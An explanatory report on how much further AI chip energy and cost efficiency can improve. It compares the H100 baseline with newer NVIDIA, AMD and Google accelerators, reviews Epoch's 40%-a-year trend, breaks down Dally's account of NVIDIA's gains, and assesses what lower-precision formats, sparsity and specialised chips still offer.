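# How Much Room Is Left in AI Hardware? Estimates of the Remaining Gains in Performance per Watt and per Dollar

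## What does it mean to say that AI hardware has room to improve?

AI hardware means the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for drawing images, or more specialised accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units. These chips mainly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026), these multiplications require orders of magnitude more computing resources than the other steps in a GPT-type language model. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten.

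Because the work is so uniform, engineers commonly judge the hardware by how much arithmetic it does per unit of energy or money. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a set of slides by the chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, puts the hardware's gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold over twelve years. Saying that room remains means that today's efficiency falls short of an estimate of the best attainable. That comparison is hard to interpret without knowing what the estimate counts and which parts of the machine it includes.

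### Arithmetic, energy and precision

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, to cover "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). That seems to include copying a number into place, which chip makers don't count in their speed ratings.

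Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, so the hardware repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and count it as two FLOP. "Operation" can mean either a MAC or a single FLOP, which may explain why two published figures differ by a factor of about two.

The joule measures energy. The watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing a chip's speed by its power therefore makes the seconds cancel:

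(FLOP per second) ÷ (joules per second) = FLOP per joule

So the FLOP/s per watt calculated from a specification sheet is the same quantity as the FLOP/J in a physics paper. Its inverse is the energy used per operation. That energy is tiny in modern chips, so it is expressed in small units: a picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 and an attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18.

Precision is the number of bits that represent each number: sixteen in FP16, eight in FP8, four in FP4. The H100, the NVIDIA GPU that several estimates use as a baseline, has two FP8 layouts. Both use one bit for the sign, but one gives four bits to the exponent and three to the digits, while the other gives five and two. FP8 numbers are coarser than FP16 numbers, but according to NVIDIA (2022), FP8 halves the storage and doubles the speed. Because speed depends on precision, an efficiency figure is incomplete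 unless it states the precision used.

### How a chip uses electricity

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. A transistor is a switch, and an H100 contains 80 billion of them. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), most of the energy used in such a chip goes to moving electric charge.

A circuit switches a transistor by moving charge onto or off its gate. In present designs, most of the energy in that charge turns to heat at each switch. This energy is proportional to the capacitance (the charge a part holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. The same rule applies to wires, because the circuit must charge a wire to send a signal along it, and a longer wire takes more charge. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for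 about half of the switching power. They think wires probably dominate now, because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed.

Transistors also leak a little current when they are nominally off, and the amount depends heavily on their design. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a value from the literature on earlier designs, the chip would waste 520 watts before doing any work. With a leakage figure for the fin-shaped transistors that became widespread in the 2010s, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

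Reading data from memory can also take far more energy than computing with it. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP16 operation uses roughly 0.15 pJ, while reading a single bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, uses about 5 pJ. These values are illustrative and vary with the hardware and the task, but the gap is large enough to remain despite that variation. Fetching one sixteen-bit number takes about 80 pJ, as much as some 500 operations on it, so a chip that used each number only once would use almost all its energy on fetching. Designers therefore place small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units and reuse each number many times before fetching another from DRAM. The H100, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, has 80 gigabytes of main memory, a 50-megabyte cache, and smaller memories nearer the arithmetic units.

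Accounts differ on how well this works. Vivienne Sze of MIT says in the proceedings of a US workshop, the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), that moving data accounts for most of AI's energy use, well ahead of computation. Dally told the same workshop that, because communication had improved, computation now accounted for most of the energy demand. He had just explained how GPUs save energy when they sit close together in a cluster, so he may have meant only the links between chips, whereas Sze's remark covers data movement of every kind. The two statements need not conflict, but they would lead a reader to different guesses about where the remaining savings lie.

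### From one transistor to a data centre

Efficiency can refer to anything from a single switch to a building, and the energy per useful operation grows at each step outwards.

Mamaluy and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, calculate that one switch of an advanced transistor takes 30 to 50 aJ. The logic alone of a complete digital MAC takes 0.1 to 5 pJ, the energy of at least a few thousand switches, because a multiplier consists of many transistors and the wires between them. A whole chip also uses energy for control circuits, memories and moving data among them. A server adds a general-purpose processor, with its own memory, that prepares work and sends it to the accelerators. A data centre adds cooling and power-conversion losses, which operators express as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing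 equipment.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Google broke down the energy used to answer a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Active AI accelerators used 58% of it, host processors and their memory 25%, idle machines kept in reserve 10%, and data-centre overhead 8% (the shares add to 101% because of rounding).

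These shares show why the possible gain in one component cannot be taken as the possible gain in the whole system. If the working accelerators used no electricity and everything else stayed the same, the energy per prompt would fall by a factor of about 2.4. In practice it would fall somewhat further, because cooler chips need less cooling, but the host processors would still use energy. Similarly, a transistor that switches with a hundredth of the energy does not make a chip a hundred times as efficient unless the wires and memory improve too. Estimates that start from the physics of a single switch have to account for the rest of the chip and the system, and some do so more thoroughly than others.

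### Headroom, and the H100 as a baseline

Headroom is the ratio of a ceiling to a baseline:

headroom = highest attainable FLOP/J ÷ present FLOP/J

The ceiling is the highest efficiency an estimate allows under its assumptions. The baseline is the efficiency of a named piece of current hardware. Both must be given for the same numerical precision.

For the baseline, the H100 makes a convenient example. NVIDIA's 2022 table gives it about 1,000 teraFLOPS at FP16, which is 10^15 FLOP per second, and its maximum power is 700 watts. Hence

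10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 700 J/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J

or about 0.7 pJ for each FLOP. Ho and colleagues use the same figure. It describes the chip alone, running at its peak rate, and real workloads fall short of that.

This calculation would give about half as much headroom if it used the 1,979 teraFLOPS that NVIDIA now lists for FP16 on the H100's product page. That figure is nearly twice the one used here, for the same 700-watt chip, because it assumes structured sparsity, a feature that skips part of the arithmetic when a network's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The 2022 table lists both rates. The lower, "dense" rate does not assume sparsity, so it is the safer baseline.

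Comparing figures at different precisions causes a larger error. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for CMOS chips is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at FP4. Dividing that by the H100's FP16 figure would give a headroom of more than 3,000-fold. Ho and colleagues therefore convert the ceiling to FP16 first. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so they divide the ceiling by sixteen. That leaves a headroom of about 207-fold. The square rule is itself an assumption, and present chips do not follow it closely. It implies a fourfold gain from FP16 to FP8, but the H100's dense rate only doubles.

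The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 fJ per operation for future hardware, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below today's system level of 10 to 100 pJ. The H100's rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 67 teraFLOPS, works out at about 10 pJ per FLOP, just inside that range, but its peak FP16 figure of 0.7 pJ is far below it. If an operation is one FLOP, the same target is only 7 to 700 times better than the H100's FP16 figure.

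### Energy, price and total compute

The number of operations per joule, the price of an operation, and the total amount of computing the world can do can change quite independently, though they are easy to confuse.

Performance per dollar depends on the price of the chip as well as the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an H100 sold for about $30,000 and would run for about five years. At 700 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost roughly $3,000. An equally fast chip at the same price that used half the power would save its owner $1,500, less than 5% of the total cost. A chip with the same FLOP/J as the H100 at a tenth of its price would cut the total from $33,000 to $6,000. As hardware gets cheaper, electricity makes up more of the cost, and Ho and colleagues point out that a limit on energy efficiency then caps the number of operations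 a dollar can buy, as long as electricity prices hold steady.

Prices can also fall for reasons other than better chips. On its H100 product page, NVIDIA quotes April 2026 benchmarks from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) cost about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200. The two chips ran the same model but with different serving software, so software accounts for part of the 4.5-fold difference.

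Total compute is efficiency multiplied by power. If one gigawatt went entirely to H100s, it would run about 1.4 million of them, for a peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Ten times as much compute could come from chips ten times as efficient on the same gigawatt, or from ten gigawatts of the same chips. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, measures chip technology in FLOP/J and counts additional chips and energy separately, as roughly five more orders of magnitude on Earth. A forecast that "AI compute" will grow a millionfold may therefore imply much less than a millionfold improvement in hardware.

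### The range of published answers

The most generous estimates compare hardware with a thermodynamic minimum called the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle go below it.

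At the low end of the published figures, Dally expects a further tenfold gain from better hardware, but gives no date and does not call it a limit. Ho and colleagues estimate about 200-fold for conventional chips. The US Department of Energy's programme for Energy Efficiency Scaling over 2 Decades, EES2 (2025), aims for 1,000-fold in microelectronics generally by doubling efficiency every two years. Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of up to 10,000-fold, measured from their own baseline. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a ceiling based on the Landauer limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude away, or roughly three-million-fold, and allow that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

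## How efficient are today's AI chips, and where did the gains come from?

By late 2026 the H100 was two generations old. NVIDIA had followed it with Blackwell and then Rubin, the GPU in its Vera Rubin systems, and AMD and Google had also released newer accelerators. At their fastest settings, the latest of these chips do roughly fourteen times as many operations per joule as the H100 does at FP16. But those settings use FP4, which has a quarter as many bits as FP16, so the gain comes partly from better hardware and partly from less precise arithmetic.

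### Peak efficiency at each precision

The table lists dense peak rates in petaFLOPS (10^15 FLOP/s). The efficiency columns show those rates divided by the chip's maximum power. A dash means the chip lacks that format or the figure is missing.

| Chip | Maximum power (W) | FP16 (petaFLOPS) | FP8 (petaFLOPS) | FP4 (petaFLOPS) | FP16 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP8 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP4 (10^12 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
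| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell in GB200 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | – | 5 | 15 | – | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | about 1,800 (press) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| AMD MI455X | over 2,000 (press) | 5.0 | 20.1 | 40.3 | under 2.5 | under 10 | under 20 |
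| Google Ironwood | undisclosed | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Google TPU 8t | undisclosed | – | – | 12.6 | – | – | – |
| Google TPU 8i | undisclosed | – | 10.1 | – | – | – | – |

NVIDIA (2026) lists most of its Blackwell rates with sparsity and says in a footnote that the dense rates are half as large. Blackwell's headline figure of 20 petaFLOPS is therefore a sparse FP4 rate, and the dense equivalent is 10. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists a sparse FP4 rate of 50 petaFLOPS for inference and a dense FP4 rate of 35 for training, so halving the sparse rate would understate the dense one.

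NVIDIA's Rubin specifications don't list the power draw of a single GPU, so the table uses the figure of roughly 1.8 kW from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. Tom's Hardware reported this figure as guidance before NVIDIA had published Rubin's FP16 rate, and the final power draw may differ.

AMD's specifications for the MI455X also omit power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates it at more than 2 kW, because a full rack draws more than 245 kW. The table's efficiencies for this chip are therefore upper limits. Dividing 245 kW among the rack's 72 GPUs gives 3.4 kW each, including the host processors and the network. Using that figure would lower the efficiencies by about 40%.

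The rates for the older MI355X come from a specification database, HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists the MI355X at 10 petaFLOPS at FP8. That is twice the table's value and appears to be the sparse rate. ServeTheHome reports that the MI455X quadruples its predecessor's FP8 speed, which is consistent with a dense rate of 5 petaFLOPS for the MI355X.

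No one outside Google can calculate its chips' performance per watt. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the chip's computing rates but not its power use, and the site XPU.pub notes that Google does not explicitly reveal the power figure. ServeTheHome reports that the newer TPU 8t has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Ironwood's fastest format is FP8 and the 8t's is FP4, so if the comparison uses each chip's fastest format, the change of format could account for the entire doubling.

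The TPU 8i's entry is the least certain in the table. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, a pod of 1,152 of these chips reaches 11.6 exaFLOPS at FP8, or 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip. The same article describes the 8t, which reaches 12.6 petaFLOPS at FP4, as about 25% faster than the 8i. It would be odd to compare the chips at different precisions, so the 8i's figure may be for FP4 instead.

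### What changed after the H100

Efficiency at FP16 has nearly stopped improving. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the A100, the H100's predecessor, at 312 teraFLOPS and 400 watts. That is about 0.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The H100 is 1.8 times as efficient as the A100, and the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. Rubin, at 1.8 kW, is as efficient as the B200.

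Efficiency at FP8 has improved much more. Rubin's 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J is 3.4 times the H100's figure and more than twice the B200's.

The two formats diverged because chip designers stopped speeding them up by the same factor. On earlier NVIDIA chips, halving the bits doubled the speed. For example, Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell for NVIDIA, showed that each of its processor blocks completes 4,096 MACs per clock cycle at FP16, 8,192 at FP8 and 16,384 at FP4. By contrast, Rubin's FP8 rate is more than four times its FP16 rate. AMD also sped up the lower-precision formats more in the MI455X, doubling the speed at FP16 and quadrupling it at FP8 and FP4.

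Blackwell Ultra, a revision of Blackwell, trades some efficiency at FP8 for more at FP4. In NVIDIA's comparison, dense FP4 speed rises by half, FP8 speed is unchanged, and maximum power rises from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Efficiency therefore rises by 29% at FP4 and falls by 14% at FP8. The stalled FP16 figure probably reflects similar choices about how to use limited chip area and power, more than any physical barrier to better FP16 hardware.

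Whether most of the gain since the H100 came from using fewer bits depends on the number format the workload started in. Moving a workload from FP8 on an H100 to FP4 on Rubin raises peak efficiency 6.9-fold. Better FP8 hardware accounts for a factor of 3.4, and the shorter format for the remaining factor of 2. Moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on Rubin raises peak efficiency about 14-fold, but better FP16 hardware accounts for a factor of only 1.6, and the switch from 16 bits to 4 for a factor of nearly 9.

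An FP4 operation is also less precise than an FP8 one. NVIDIA's version of the format, NVFP4, recovers some of the lost precision by giving each block of sixteen numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. Each number then takes about 4.5 bits, so NVIDIA quotes a 1.8-fold memory saving over FP8 rather than 2-fold. The company says accuracy for inference on its own hardware is often within about 1% of FP8.

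All the Rubin ratios depend on the unofficial figure of 1.8 kW. NVIDIA says that 40,000 Rubin GPUs fit into a 100-megawatt data centre, which allows a cruder check. Each GPU would have 2.5 kW for the chip and everything around it. Rubin would then reach 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J at FP8, still 2.5 times the figure for an H100 chip on its own, but its lead at FP16 would shrink to 13%. NVIDIA's performance totals for such a site are just the number of GPUs multiplied by the peak rate, so they don't establish that all the chips could run at that rate at the same time within 100 megawatts.

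NVIDIA advertises much larger improvements than any of these. It claims 25 times the energy efficiency for a GB200 rack over air-cooled H100 systems, and up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin over GB200. Peak FLOP/J improves about 2.9-fold from H100 to GB200, including the move from FP8 to FP4, and 2.3-fold from GB200 to Rubin at FP4. The advertised figures are company estimates for inference on particular large models, where speed also depends on memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA credits the GB200's 72-GPU rack with overcoming communication bottlenecks. Because these figures describe whole systems on favourable tasks, treating them as a trend in chip efficiency would produce forecasts that are far too high.

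### The trend of 40% a year

The usual source for the long-run trend is the research institute Epoch AI. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. Rahman's figures for the leading chips use the 16-bit rate of their matrix units ("tensor-FP16"). In those figures, Meta's MTIA achieves up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J, more than the H100.

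A trend measured at a fixed 16 bits excludes any gains from FP8 and FP4. Epoch's speed trend also excludes them. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year and describes new number formats and tensor cores (NVIDIA's name for its matrix units) as additional improvements.

Epoch AI does not seem to have updated the fit. Its page *AI energy use*, which lists the institute's work up to September 2026, repeats the figure of roughly 40% without a new calculation. The trend was therefore published before Rubin and the MI455X existed as products, so the table allows a rough test of it. The H100 and Rubin are about four years apart, and growth of 40% a year over that time would give a 3.8-fold gain. The actual gain was 3.4-fold at FP8 (36% a year) and 1.6-fold at FP16 (12% a year). Comparing each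 chip at its fastest dense format gives 62% a year. Two chips and a press estimate of power are weak evidence for a growth rate, but they suggest that a new fit would show a marked slowdown at FP16 and not at FP8.

Whole machines seem to have improved more slowly than the best chips. In Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold each year while their power doubled. This implies that efficiency rose about 25% a year, but the estimate is sensitive to rounding. If power grew 1.9-fold, the gain would be 32%.

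### Dally's account of twelve years of gains

Dally reports a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2024, or 81% a year. Epoch's rate of 40% a year would give only a 57-fold gain over the same twelve years. Much of the gap comes from what Dally counts.

His chart of single-chip inference performance shows a roughly 5,000-fold rise, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's K20X to 20,000 trillion for the B200. The vertical axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", for trillions of operations on 8-bit integers, but most of the points use another number format or assume sparsity, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. The K20X figure is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The A100's 1,248 is exactly twice the dense INT8 rate in AnandTech's table, so it assumes sparsity. The H100's 4,000 is a sparse FP8 rate, and the B200's 20,000 is a sparse FP4 rate. The chart thus compares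 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with sparse 4-bit arithmetic in 2024.

Dally divides the rise into five factors and gives a lower and a higher value for two of them. The lower values match those in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on NVIDIA's blog about an earlier Dally talk, which covered the decade up to the H100. The higher values presumably extend the series to the B200.

| Source of gain | Up to the H100 | Up to the B200 |
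|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Rise on the chart | 1,015× | 5,076× |

Read this way, the factors multiply to within about 5% of the gain shown in the chart. The lower values combined with the doubled die would give only a 2,000-fold gain. The agreement shows that the list is consistent with the chart, but it isn't independent evidence for any single factor, because Dally may have chosen some of them to make the product match.

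The factors also describe speed, and efficiency rose only a quarter as much, so power per chip roughly quadrupled. Doubling the silicon doubles both speed and power and saves no energy per operation. The remaining factors multiply to 2,400, still nearly twice the 1,250-fold efficiency gain that Dally claims. At least one of them must therefore have raised speed more than it saved energy, but the slides don't list the separate energy factors needed to identify it.

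The largest gain came from representing numbers with fewer bits. Dally credits the move from 32 bits to 4 with a 32-fold gain. That is more than the 8-fold reduction in bits, but half the 64-fold gain expected under Ho and colleagues' rule, in which the gain grows with the square of the reduction.

Complex instructions save energy because each one does more arithmetic for the same fixed overhead. Before a GPU can multiply numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction. His values come from a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, older than any chip on his chart, so the ratios matter more than the absolute amounts.

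A single FP16 multiply-add uses 1.5 pJ, but an instruction that performs just one uses 31.5 pJ, 95% of it overhead. A matrix instruction, which multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once, uses 110 pJ for arithmetic and the same 30 pJ for overhead. If each multiply-add still takes 1.5 pJ, the instruction performs about 73 of them for 140 pJ. Issuing them separately would take 2,300 pJ, or 16 times as much. This rough reconstruction is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

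His slide makes the fall in overhead look steeper than it was because it mixes two measures. It lists overheads of 2,000% for a single multiply-add, 500% for an instruction that performs four, and 22% and 16% for matrix instructions on FP16 numbers and 8-bit integers. The first two figures are relative to the arithmetic alone, but the last two are shares of the total. Relative to the arithmetic, the matrix instructions have overheads of 27% and 19%.

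Better manufacturing accounts for surprisingly little of the thousandfold gain. Merritt reports that NVIDIA's move from its 28-nanometre generation to its 5-nanometre one contributed only a factor of 2.5. The National Academies proceedings report that Dally attributed the gains to number representation and not to smaller transistors, which overstates what his slides show. Rahman instead lists rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements first among the causes of Epoch's trend. That trend holds the number format at sixteen bits, so it barely reflects changes in number representation, Dally's largest factor, which makes manufacturing look more important.

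Dally also works for NVIDIA, and his breakdown gives most of the credit to NVIDIA's design decisions and little to the company that manufactures its chips. Merritt's post comes from NVIDIA too. The specifications support the overall rise in speed, but no outside source has checked how much each cause contributed.

Removing the contributions of sparsity and number representation from the 1,250-fold gain leaves about 20-fold over twelve years, or 28% a year. This assumes that both cut energy use by the same factor as they raised speed. If they saved less energy, the remaining gain is larger and closer to Epoch's 40%. In either case, most of NVIDIA's gain came from changing the arithmetic. Dally told the National Academies workshop that most of the gains available from number representation, like those from complex instructions, had already been made.

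## Which of the past sources of improvement still have something to give?

On the closing slide of his talk, Dally forecasts a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number representation and data movement combined, without giving a figure for each. He separately forecasts a 10- to 100-fold gain from smaller and more specialised models, which would be a gain in software.

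Dally's recorded remarks in the discussion don't fit this slide well. According to the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), the workshop proceedings chapter on this session, he first said in answer to a question that number representation still has potential. Later, on a panel, he called number representation and complex instructions "largely mined out", in the proceedings' paraphrase, and said he expected the next gains to come from sparsity. The two remarks are compatible only if number representation supplies a small part of the factor of ten. If it supplied one more doubling, sparsity and data movement together would have to supply a factor of five. Dally expected little from smaller transistors.

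### Fewer bits per number

Ho and colleagues' square rule follows from how a binary multiplier works. As in long multiplication, it multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other and adds the results in columns. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64 of these one-bit products and multiplying two 4-bit integers takes 16, so halving the bits cuts the multiplier's energy to roughly a quarter.

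Floating-point numbers follow the rule less closely, because the circuit multiplies only their digits and adds their exponents. An FP16 number has eleven binary digits, counting a leading 1 that isn't stored, so a multiplication takes 121 one-bit products. The more precise FP8 layout has four digits and takes 16. The usual FP4 layout uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, which makes two digits with the unstored 1, so it takes 4. At that point the multiplier is very small, and most of the remaining energy goes to the circuits around it.

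Four-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then to one. Under the square rule, those two halvings would give a 16-fold gain. If each halving only doubled the speed at the same power, as on the H100, the gain would be fourfold.

Adding up the products limits the gain further. The product of two 4-bit integers has 8 bits, and a running total of 1,024 such products needs about 18. With 1-bit numbers, the total still needs about 12. Counting one adder cell for each one-bit product and one for each bit of the total gives 34 cells at four bits, 18 at two and 13 at one, so going from four bits to one saves only a factor of 2.6. A circuit that adds the products in a tree can use narrower adders and might save about twice as much. Either way, the sixteenfold gain looks out of reach. If 1-bit numbers kept NVFP4's 8-bit scale factor for each block of sixteen, each would take 1.5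 bits against 4.5 today, so storage would shrink threefold rather than fourfold.

All this assumes that the model works equally well with less precise numbers. A model with less precise weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) may need more of them to reach the same quality. If a 2-bit model needed twice as many weights as a 4-bit one, it would take up the same storage and do twice as many multiplications, so little of the saving would remain.

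One commercial product has gone below four bits for part of a model. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, makes a chip called HC1 with a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. According to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026), the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and the company's next generation will use 4-bit weights. Taalas has an unusually strong reason to save bits, because each extra bit takes up silicon. Its move to a uniform four bits is therefore mild evidence that 3-bit weights are hard to use well, though this is one company's choice about one small model.

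Training has more room to lower its precision than inference does, because it started from a higher one. But Dally told the workshop that precision is harder to reduce in training, because training efficiency is harder to measure. *Research POV* (2025), a post by Together AI, which runs AI models on rented GPUs, lists FP4 training among the gains still available. Rubin's peak dense rate is twice as high in FP4 as in FP8, so a training run that switched from FP8 to FP4 without losing quality could run up to twice as fast on existing hardware.

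### Skipping zeros

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save energy by skipping the multiplication. Many of a network's weights are close to zero, and engineers can set these to exactly zero and retrain the network to recover its accuracy.

Unstructured sparsity allows zeros anywhere among the weights. If nine weights in ten are zero, skipping them could in theory reduce the number of multiplications tenfold. Structured sparsity restricts where the zeros fall. NVIDIA's standard scheme keeps at most two non-zero weights in each group of four, which limits the reduction to twofold but makes the work in each group predictable.

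Recording where the non-zero weights are offsets part of the saving from sparsity. In the two-of-four pattern, each weight that remains needs a 2-bit label. Four 16-bit weights therefore shrink from 64 bits to 36, a 1.8-fold reduction, but four 4-bit weights shrink only from 16 bits to 12, a 1.3-fold reduction. Because sparsity saves less when weights use fewer bits, multiplying the separate gains from sparsity and shorter numbers overstates what a chip can get from both.

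Unstructured sparsity takes more bits to record. A non-zero weight in a row of 1,024 needs a 10-bit label if the chip stores its full position. If weights are 4 bits each and 90% are zero, storage then falls by a factor of 2.9, compared with 10 without the labels. More efficient encodings shorten the labels but don't remove them.

Uneven work also reduces the gain from sparsity. If many arithmetic units run in step and have an average of 100 non-zero weights each, but one has 130, the others must wait for it and nearly a quarter of the capacity sits idle. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), a survey of accelerator designs, warns that indexing and uneven loads can cancel the energy saving from irregular sparsity. Even the rated speedup from structured sparsity isn't always the expected factor of two. Rubin's sparse FP4 rate of 50 petaFLOPS is only 1.4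 times its dense rate.

Dally sees potential in making both weights and activations sparse. Activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, change with every input, so the chip has to find their zeros as it runs. If half the weights and half the activations were zero, independently of each other, only a quarter of the products would be nonzero. That would be a fourfold saving in theory, twice what the two-of-four scheme offers. According to the proceedings, effective sparse hardware for GPUs still needs research.

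Dally's tenfold improvement is ambitious but not unreasonable. If number formats and sparsity each gave a factor of 2, data movement would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. Some of the improvement may already have been achieved. The newest chip in his talk was the B200, and Rubin's peak efficiency at FP4 is about 2.2 times as high. By that measure, a factor of 4.6 remains.

### The test chip that reached 95.6 TOPS/W

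Dally's slides also describe an experimental NVIDIA chip that reached about ten times the B200's efficiency under favourable conditions. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 9.0 trillion for the B200 at dense FP4.

The chip is an inference accelerator for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. TSMC made it in a 5-nanometre process, and it measures 0.153 square millimetres. In each clock cycle it performs 1,024 MACs on 4-bit integers or 512 on 8-bit ones. Each short run of numbers shares a scale factor, much as in NVFP4, and Dally puts the energy overhead of this scaling at 0.8%, measured at 0.67 volts.

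The record figure depends on two conditions. One is a supply of 0.46 volts, the lowest in the chip's operating range, which extends to 1.05 volts. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.05 volts to 0.46 should cut it by a factor of about 5.2. The title of the chip's 2022 conference paper gives its efficiency as 17 to 95.6 TOPS/W, a factor of 5.6, so voltage could explain nearly all of the difference.

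Low voltage makes transistors slow. The chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and the lowest frequency presumably belongs to the lowest voltage. At 152 megahertz, the chip does 0.31 trillion operations per second and uses about 3 milliwatts. Matching the B200's dense FP4 rate would take about 29,000 copies. They would cover about 4,400 square millimetres, the area of more than five chips of the largest size that manufacturers normally make. The B200 has two such chips, which also hold its memory and communication circuits. Running slowly saves electricity but takes much more silicon, which is not worthwhile while the chip costs its owner far more than the power.

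The other condition is that half the entries in the input matrices were zeros. Operations on zeros still count towards the total, but they switch fewer transistors. Dense inputs would lower the figure, perhaps to half or less.

The proceedings forecast from this result that next-generation technology will provide 100 TOPS/W. Rubin's peak is 19 TOPS/W at dense FP4 and about 28 with sparsity, assuming the press estimate of its power is right. The test chip shows that silicon can do arithmetic at roughly 10 fJ per operation. A product would also need energy for large memories, links and an acceptable speed.

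### More specialised chips

Specialised hardware saves energy by dropping whatever its task doesn't need. GPUs have already made much of that saving. In Dally's figures, matrix instructions have cut the overhead to 27% of the arithmetic energy or less, so removing the rest would make a chip only 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient. The proceedings put the present overhead below 10%, which would leave even less to gain.

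Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much specialisation had contributed to earlier chips. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of what a chip should achieve given its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power. Dividing a chip's actual gain by this expected gain gives what they call the chip specialisation return:

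specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

Speed per unit of chip area rose 510-fold in one series of Bitcoin mining chips. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of only 1.7 from design.

They applied the measure to four uses of chips. To project further gains, they plotted the best designs against their physical capability and extended the trend to a 5-nanometre process, once as a straight line and once as a flattening curve. The two projections give the ranges below.

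| Use | Past gain in speed | Specialisation return | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics, GPUs | 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition, reprogrammable chips | 22.5× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
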